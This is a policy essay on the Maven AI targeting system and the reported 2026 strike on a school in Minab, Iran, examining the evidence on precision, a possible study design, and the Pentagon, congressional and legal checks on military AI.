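According to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war with Iran hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February, the war's first day. Several Tomahawk missiles struck the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that 123 of them were children. Iranian authorities have given totals from 155 to more than 175.

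The Pentagon has said little about the school strike in Iran. The military initially found in March that a US "targeting error" was to blame, according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A fuller investigation began that month and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but its results had not come out by July, and the military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July.

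The UN mission published its own findings in September. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that US forces had aimed at the building without properly checking whether it was now a school. It rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring military site had gone astray. It called the failure to check "beyond mere negligence" and judged that US forces had acted recklessly, which is different from knowingly attacking a school. The same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), which makes it hard to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran.

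Most accounts, including Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), trace the mistake to the outdated intelligence record of the former naval site. They differ more on what AI contributed. Outlook India reports that the Pentagon's investigation found that both the outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, but says AI's role is unresolved because the inquiry remains unpublished. Both claims are second-hand but plausible, since Maven reportedly supported nearly all US strikes in the war. However, "recommended" could mean very different things.

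Maven's detectors mostly look for equipment, so a building on an old military site probably entered the platform as a database entry. In that case, people made the original error, and the software may have ranked the site, matched it with a missile and passed it on. This would still be a serious failure, because a program that compared new satellite images with old ones could have flagged the change.

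Lawfare blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI in the kill chain. The blogger benvanroo similarly argues in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that human intelligence failed and that people blamed AI because it was nearby. Such failures can happen without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after planners relied on outdated maps. But an army that can attack more targets in a day can also act on more of its existing errors before anyone finds them.

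David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, since American practice requires it, but that person may not have looked at a recent picture first.

### The evidence for greater precision

Advocates of AI targeting often say that it makes strikes more precise, which can mean either that weapons hit the point they were aimed at or that their users aimed at the right thing. The missiles at Minab were apparently very precise in the first sense. The autonomous guidance that raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones also improves precision in that sense, while the pilot still chooses the target. It can still spare civilians, because a drone that misses a tank may hit a house, but nobody has published figures on how often that happens.

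*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 study, provides better evidence on the choice of target. It reviewed thousands of incidents over about 15 years, including in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, to find out how attackers came to harm civilians and where AI might help. In one incident, a pilot confused the location of a threat with that of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked the wrong place. Software could plausibly catch such a mistake by comparing the pilot's aim point with the positions already on the map and giving a warning.

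The study makes a good case that software could address the causes of many deaths, but it doesn't show that software has prevented any. A review of past accidents can suggest which mistakes a tool might have caught, but it can't measure how many new mistakes the tool would introduce or how many extra strikes it would make possible. The Barisha strike would be hard to predict from a list of failures by human observers, because the observers there missed the vehicle and, without the software, nobody would have attacked it.

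Central Command seems to have accepted part of the argument after Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way is sensible, because a program can check every site on a target list against last week's images without the lapses that boredom causes in people. If it mistakes a barracks for a school, an analyst spends a few minutes checking the site. The danger is that it misses a real school and the analyst stops looking. No results from the new checks are public.

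In a more general reply to Airwars, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures in the statement that Bot Mutiny quotes. benvanroo admits that nobody is measuring the precision that is supposed to save lives, and compares Minab with a crash in which a human driver hits a self-driving car and people blame the car. The comparison supports AI targeting less than it seems to, because regulators can compare crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and human drivers, but no such figure exists for strikes.

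The claim of greater precision fails the same standard as the Somalia analysis. A convincing case would need to compare strikes made with and without the software in similar conditions, using reliable counts of the civilians harmed in each. In the best-known direct comparison, the test made public in 2024, human analysts did better than Maven, but the test is old and involved no strikes. The Iran war alone cannot provide a comparison either. Brian Hudson says in Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, which leaves hardly any to compare them with.

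The argument that AI targeting spares civilians is strongest for software that checks targets and weakest for software that finds them. But if strikes became 2.4 times as frequent, as they did in Somalia, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by 58% to keep the total from rising.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would first need a list of every strike in a campaign and the software that contributed to each. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, whose *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* is a joint report with Airwars, describes these systems as several kinds of algorithm chained together, each with its own flaws. The list should therefore show whether a model found the target, ranked it, summarised the intelligence or looked for civilians nearby. Finding targets and checking them could have opposite effects on harm, and recording only whether AI was used would hide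 both effects.

Some of this information may already exist. According to Airwars, by 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was putting a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into each strike's file, Central Command could have quickly answered the question about al-Rawi.

The strikes would also have to be comparable. Hitting a launcher in an empty desert puts far fewer civilians at risk than hitting a house in a crowded town, so researchers could learn little about the software's effect by averaging the two. They would match strikes by the type of target, the number of people nearby, the weapon, the time available and the rules then in force.

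They could also compare units that received Maven at different times. Suppose one unit got it in December 2017 and another, under the same rules, got it a year later. If harm per strike rose by ten percentage points in both units during that year, the rules or the fighting probably explain the rise. If it rose by ten in the first and only two in the second, the software may well explain the difference. This method, known as difference-in-differences, would have removed much of the problem with the Somalia figures. It would still mislead if commanders sent Maven first to places where the fighting was about to get worse.

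A study would need to define harm the same way throughout. Deaths per strike is an obvious measure, but a few very deadly strikes can dominate it. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that, by the Pentagon's own count, two US attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. The share of strikes that harm any civilians is steadier, but it counts a strike that breaks one person's arm the same as one that destroys a school. A study should report both measures and the total number of civilians harmed, since the total could rise even as the other two fall.

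The people who assess whether a strike harmed civilians should see both the military's video and testimony from the ground, because the two can lead to very different counts. Africa Command has admitted two civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates at least 71. Assessors should not be told whether the strike used AI, because their expectations of the software could bias them.

If 20% of strikes harmed civilians without the software and 15% did with it, the study would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 1.5%, it would need about 11,000 in each. The 64 and 153 strikes in Somalia were enough to reliably detect a change only if the risk more than doubled.

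Replaying old cases would give a partial answer much sooner. Researchers could assemble target files from past campaigns, including some that later turned out to be mistakes, and remove any information that analysts didn't have at the time. They would then randomly assign teams to work with or without the software and count how many of the mistaken targets each team approved. The Minab file would be an obvious choice, provided the teams didn't recognise it. Random assignment would make the groups comparable, which can't be guaranteed with wartime records. The experiment wouldn't show whether commanders with faster software order more strikes, so wartime data would still matter.

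The study would persuade few people if the command that ordered the strikes also ran it. Outside researchers would need security clearances, access to the complete list of strikes and the right to publish the rates, whatever they turned out to be, though they could leave out names, places and dates. Even the basic numbers are getting harder to find, because Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates in 2025, as DeCamp notes.

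## Who checks compliance and what follows a breach

When an American strike goes wrong, the command that ordered it usually investigates first. Other bodies can then examine the investigation, the weapon or the policy behind the strike, but most of them can only advise.

### Commanders, lawyers and reviewers

Commanders have the fullest view of a strike and the most direct power over it. They can open the target file, ask an analyst what a label is based on, refuse the strike or tell staff to stop using a detector. Military lawyers work in the larger targeting cells and read the same files. They can't veto a strike, but a commander who overrules a lawyer's written objection risks personal consequences if civilians die. The military doesn't publish how many strikes its commanders and lawyers stop.

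Troops must report suspected violations of the law of war, and the response can range from retraining to a court-martial. Dereliction of duty is a crime even when it results from negligence, so prosecutors needn't prove that an officer meant to hit civilians, but they rarely bring such cases over mistaken strikes. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff mistook an aid worker for a bomber. An Air Force investigator blamed errors including confirmation bias but found no violation of law, and the military punished nobody.

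The lawyers' position has weakened since. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That September the Pentagon agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the immigration courts. A statute bars anyone in the department from interfering with the independent advice of the services' chief lawyers, but the administration can still replace them. The effect on legal advice about targets is hard to measure, though a junior lawyer might now hesitate to object.

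The military services' lawyers also review new weapons. A finding that a weapon is unlawful should stop the Pentagon from buying it, so this is in principle one of the strongest checks. But the lawyers review a weapon's design and intended use, not the strikes later carried out with it, and most of their opinions are unpublished. It is unclear whether they have reviewed the Maven Smart System.

The senior review of autonomous weapons can also stop a system, but it cannot stop Maven as long as an officer approves each target. No weapon had needed this review by 2019, and no refusal has become public since. The review became less independent in August 2025, because the under secretary for research and engineering, who takes part in it at the development stage, began overseeing the Pentagon's AI office as well.

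### The testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent examiner. The director's office checks whether weapons work for ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

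For a major weapon, the director must approve the plan for operational tests, and full production can't begin until the office has reported on the results. But the office can't forbid the armed forces to use a weapon. By the time the F-35 fighter was approved for full production in March 2024, its manufacturer had already delivered almost 1,000 aircraft. The power to delay full production matters even less for software, which has no production line and can be extended to more users by creating accounts.

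On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote that a review had found work that was redundant or not required by law. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August 2026, Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. They took those numbers from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. But the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Warren and Norcross don't mention that the office had regained some posts.

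The recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment team, whose work is probably the most relevant to software like Maven, fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had only five in January.

The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. By GAO's figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios understate the increase in workload, because the office also lost its outside analysts. In a letter obtained by CBS News, the head of the Institute for Defense Analyses told staff that the Pentagon was ending all their tasks for the office. For about two months, the office's remaining staff couldn't use the institute's central store of test data. Some of them also had to oversee weapons outside their expertise.

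GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but limited "the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

Hegseth defended the cuts mainly on grounds of speed. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts could get weapons to troops sooner, but feared losing independent oversight. The argument has some merit for software, since testers learn little from a year-long test of a product that changes every 90 days. But that is a reason to involve testers from the start rather than to employ fewer of them. A December 2025 GAO report listed early involvement as good practice,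 and by August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations.

It is unclear whether Maven is among the 173 programmes. By law, the office must oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that its director or the defence secretary designates as major, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Software bought through the Pentagon's special software route doesn't normally count as major, whatever it costs. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on another fast route, for rapid prototyping and fielding. GAO reported a concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests.

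### What Congress did about the cuts

Members of Congress objected early to the cuts. In June 2025 House appropriators wanted Hegseth to explain them (Bertuca, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*, 2025). A month later the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the GAO audit. The defence act for fiscal 2026 then required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

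The Pentagon's next budget request would nevertheless cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Warren and Norcross wrote that the department was not meeting the act's requirement. They have a good case, given what the auditors found, but the secretary can dispute how much funding is enough.

Congress has not settled the amount. On 8 December the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee proposed extending temporary funding until 19 March 2027. The proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), contains no full-year defence budget. Temporary funding usually continues at about the previous year's rate, so the extension would only postpone the proposed cut, and it wouldn't restore what the office lost in 2025.

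Another dispute concerns the office's annual reports, which describe faults in major weapons. The office had removed all the unclassified reports from its website by the end of July 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). If a report is classified or restricted, the law requires the director to give Congress a version that anyone may read.

Congress may reverse part of this. The office's deputy directors were senior civilians who could argue on more equal terms with the generals who run weapons programmes, until the 2025 cuts replaced them with lower-ranking staff. The House's draft defence bill in June included a section on the deputies, and its 8 December version has a section on both the deputies and the "availability of annual reports". But the House and Senate released separate versions of the bill that day and still had differences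 to resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Civilian harm staff, the inspector general and GAO

In 2022 the Pentagon planned to create about 150 posts for reducing civilian harm, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. These staff help commands plan for the presence of civilians, investigate reported harm and learn from mistakes. They can see strike records and warn a commander, but they can't stop a strike or a software release.

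In March 2025, news organisations reported that Hegseth meant to close the centre and the Pentagon office that handled the policy. Congress had written the centre into law, so Hegseth couldn't formally abolish it alone, but he could leave it with few staff. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the proposals in Congress on military AI still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. The centre's staff could fill one such gap by recording, after every reported case of harm, whether AI helped choose the target.

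The Pentagon's inspector general has wider access and can demand documents and testimony. The defence secretary may block an inquiry to protect operations or intelligence but must tell Congress. The inspector general can report and make recommendations but can't halt a programme. In January 2022 the office published an evaluation of Maven that covered the monitoring of contractors, not the accuracy of the targets.

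President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025 along with more than a dozen counterparts in other departments. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. Days later Hegseth ordered changes meant to help the department's inspectors close weak complaints faster. The changes could clear away trivial cases, but they could also discourage an analyst from reporting that colleagues approve detections without looking at them.

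GAO is outside the Pentagon, so Hegseth can't dismiss its leaders or cut its staff. House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by nearly half in 2025, but the final law kept it level. GAO's auditors can examine classified programmes, though they depend on the department for access to records and people. Their October 2026 finding that Pentagon projects didn't always follow the department's AI guidelines is probably the best public evidence that anyone checks the principles. GAO can't block a deployment, and its findings don't oblige anyone to stop using a system.

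Congress itself can do much more. It can summon officials, read secret records, withhold money and ban a system outright. It has mostly supported Maven. For fiscal 2021, for example, negotiators from both chambers agreed to the full $250 million the Pentagon had requested for it. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of attacks on alleged drug boats. That is a tiny sum for the department, but lawmakers could use the same method to demand Maven's rejection rates or test results.

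### When the AI office checks its own product

The Pentagon's AI office has to spread the use of AI, manage Maven and issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. Hegseth judges the office partly by how fast it delivers AI. If a test showed that a new detector mistook wet farm lorries for rocket launchers, officials in that same office should delay its release. They may well do so, but outsiders could not tell a careful approval from a lenient one.

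The officials above the office have the same conflict. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the office but also has to promote new technology. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, who is above Michael, ordered Maven's expansion and can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. Overlapping roles already mattered in the dispute with Anthropic, in which Michael both negotiated and assessed risk.

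Developers and testers who work together can fix a fault within days, and a distant examiner might not understand the software. The Pentagon could keep these advantages by leaving the testers where they are but sending their results to the independent testing office at the same time. The director of that office would also need the power to hold back a release that failed, because otherwise soldiers could go on using the detector after the director had documented the fault.

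### Admiral Whitworth's doubts

The best-known internal challenge to Maven came from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former intelligence director of SEAL Team 6 who had served on the military's targeting committee for nearly two decades. Whitworth spent years questioning whether the project was worth its cost, according to Hvylya's *From skeptic to true believer*, which summarises Katrina Manson's reporting. He also worried about who was accountable, what records the programme kept and whether the AI was skipping crucial targeting steps. One confrontation between Whitworth and Drew Cukor, Maven's founding chief, became famous inside the Pentagon.

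These were the right questions, because a step that looks like needless delay to an engineer may be the point at which somebody checks whether a farmhouse beside a launcher is occupied. Whitworth knew the process well enough to notice if such a step was missing, and he was senior enough that the people running the programme couldn't easily ignore him.

In June 2022 Whitworth became director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), as the agency was preparing to take over much of Maven. He became one of the project's strongest supporters. In remarks NGA published in 2024, he praised Maven's computer vision and said that "real-world combat commanders" were using it. In May 2025 he said that the number of Maven users in the armed services had quadrupled in a year (Defense One, 2025).

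Whitworth may have changed his mind because the programme improved. His agency put its part of Maven through a formal approval process and began labelling AI-made intelligence, which partly addresses the worry about records. But by then he was responsible for the programme's success, which may also have influenced him. The public accounts don't list which targeting steps the programme changed because of his objections.

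The episode is good evidence that officers challenge AI targeting from within, but weaker evidence that such challenges are a reliable check, because this one depended on an experienced admiral asking awkward questions. When he took charge of much of the project, nobody was required to replace him as its critic.

### Checks in the new drone command

In July 2026 Hegseth also created the post of manager for unmanned weapons and defences, which reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters.

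*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November. Officials were to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The two people setting it up, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth.

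The approved mission is to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to make an enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't mention testing, legal review or human judgment. It doesn't have to cover everything, and Directive 3000.09 applies across the department. But the plan gives the command "service-like authorities", which probably include the power to buy weapons and train forces. In the existing services, testers and lawyers outside the programme offices provide some check on those offices. The new command will need its own testers and lawyers, or a firm arrangement to use those of the services.

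A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, so lawmakers have some bargaining power. They could make the command's testers report to someone other than its commander, or require the senior review to finish before the command buys a weapon in large numbers. Special Operations Command, which has similar powers, answers partly to a civilian assistant secretary, and Congress could copy that arrangement. But under the November memo, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could then set up much of the organisation without the conditions that Congress might attach to a new law.

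The plan also leaves it somewhat unclear who is responsible for mistakes. If Maven nominates a truck as a target and one of the new command's drones attacks it, the AI office will have managed the software, the command will have supplied the drone, and a regional commander will probably have ordered the strike. Somebody should decide before October 2027 which of them must test the software and drone together.

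### Why victims rarely get to court

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The law that allows most negligence claims against it excludes claims over wartime combat and injuries abroad. Relatives of those killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued both the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, ruling that the combat exclusion protected the companies too. The United States paid the families $61.8 million in 1996 under a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability. A suit against Palantir over a target in the Iran war would probably fail because of the same combat exclusion.

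Judges also defer to the executive on military decisions. In 2012 an American strike in Yemen killed two relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2017 that judges could not review the decision to attack. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke", though she accepted that precedent required the ruling.

Courts have reasonable grounds to defer, since judges lack military expertise and commanders can't wait for a hearing during an attack. But reviewing a strike five years later wouldn't delay anyone, so the concern about delay is a stronger argument against injunctions than against compensation. It is also uncomfortable that no court would examine the Pentagon's reasons for killing bin Ali Jaber's relatives, although two courts closely examined its reasons for excluding Anthropic.

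Foreign courts offer little more, because state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims over what another country's armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012 even for Nazi war crimes. Members of the bin Ali Jaber family therefore sued Germany over the American air base at Ramstein, which relays signals to drones. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, though it accepted that Germany could sometimes have a duty to protect people abroad.

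The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not states. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court has no jurisdiction over American strikes in Iran unless Iran accepts it or the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States could veto a referral. In 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and prosecutors.

### Tracing a strike to a recommendation

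A court that agreed to hear a case would still need evidence, and most of it is secret. The government can ask a judge to exclude state secrets even when this ends the lawsuit. Secrecy also makes it hard for victims to know what to ask for. Lawfare's reviewer found it "hard to fathom" how Manson, an experienced reporter on the subject, had obtained so much information about Maven, and a farmer whose lorry was hit is far less likely to learn which software identified it.

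The military may not know either, as Central Command admitted about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

Even a complete log would leave questions about why an officer approved a strike. Suppose it shows that Maven marked a lorry in an orchard as a launcher at 09:10 and that an officer approved the strike at 09:44. In between, an informant reported rockets in the same orchard. The officer might have approved the strike on the informant's word alone, or might have believed the informant only because of Maven's label. An investigator would have to ask what the officer would have done without the software, and the officer may not know.

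Investigators can avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether the officer followed the procedure. If the rules required someone to check a recent image and nobody opened one, that is a breach whatever the software contributed. This is a good reason to write specific duties, because a missed check is much easier to prove than a lack of "appropriate" judgment.

### Discipline that outsiders can't see

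Defenders of the present system reply that public cases are a poor measure of discipline. The public doesn't usually hear when an officer rejects a doubtful target. A commander may quietly remove a careless analyst, and a private reprimand can end an officer's career. Defenders add that commanders have their own reason to be careful, because a missile fired at a farm lorry can't be used against a real launcher.

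This reply is partly right, because a lack of trials does not mean that nobody enforces anything. The 18th Airborne Corps switched off inaccurate algorithms without any outside body telling it to, and Whitworth challenged Maven without a court order. The military also disciplined staff over the Kunduz hospital attack without taking anyone to court.

Even if private discipline works well, other units can't learn from a reprimand they never hear about, and an army could describe a lax system in the same reassuring terms. The Pentagon could support its assurances by publishing yearly totals of the models it withdrew and the people it disciplined. The Senate's proposed incident repository would collect some of this information, but mostly for officials and Congress.

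The five AI principles of 2020 have no penalties of their own, so any punishment has to come from military law, ordinary employment rules or a decision about the programme.

| Principle | Responsible body | Public evidence of use | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | Three senior officials for autonomous weapons; commanders in operations | No weapon had needed the senior review by 2019; no refusal known since | Refusal to approve a weapon; discipline for an officer |
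| Distinction and precautions | Commanders, advised by lawyers | Inquiries after some mistaken strikes; no count of strikes stopped beforehand | Anything from retraining to a court-martial |
| Lawful weapons | The services' lawyers | Most opinions unpublished | The Pentagon may not buy the weapon |
| Responsible AI | Commanders and the AI office | Discipline after mistaken strikes, but no known case about relying on AI | Reprimand or removal; court-martial for a crime |
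| Equitable AI | The AI office | No known enforcement case | None specified |
| Traceable AI | The AI office; the inspector general and GAO can audit it | GAO found that projects didn't always follow the AI guidelines | Recommendations; Congress can withhold money |
| Reliable AI | The AI office; the testing office for programmes it oversees | Test reports, which the testing office has taken off its website | Delay to full production of a major weapon; no clear equivalent for software |
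| Governable AI | Operators and commanders | The 18th Airborne Corps switched off inaccurate algorithms | Switching off the system |
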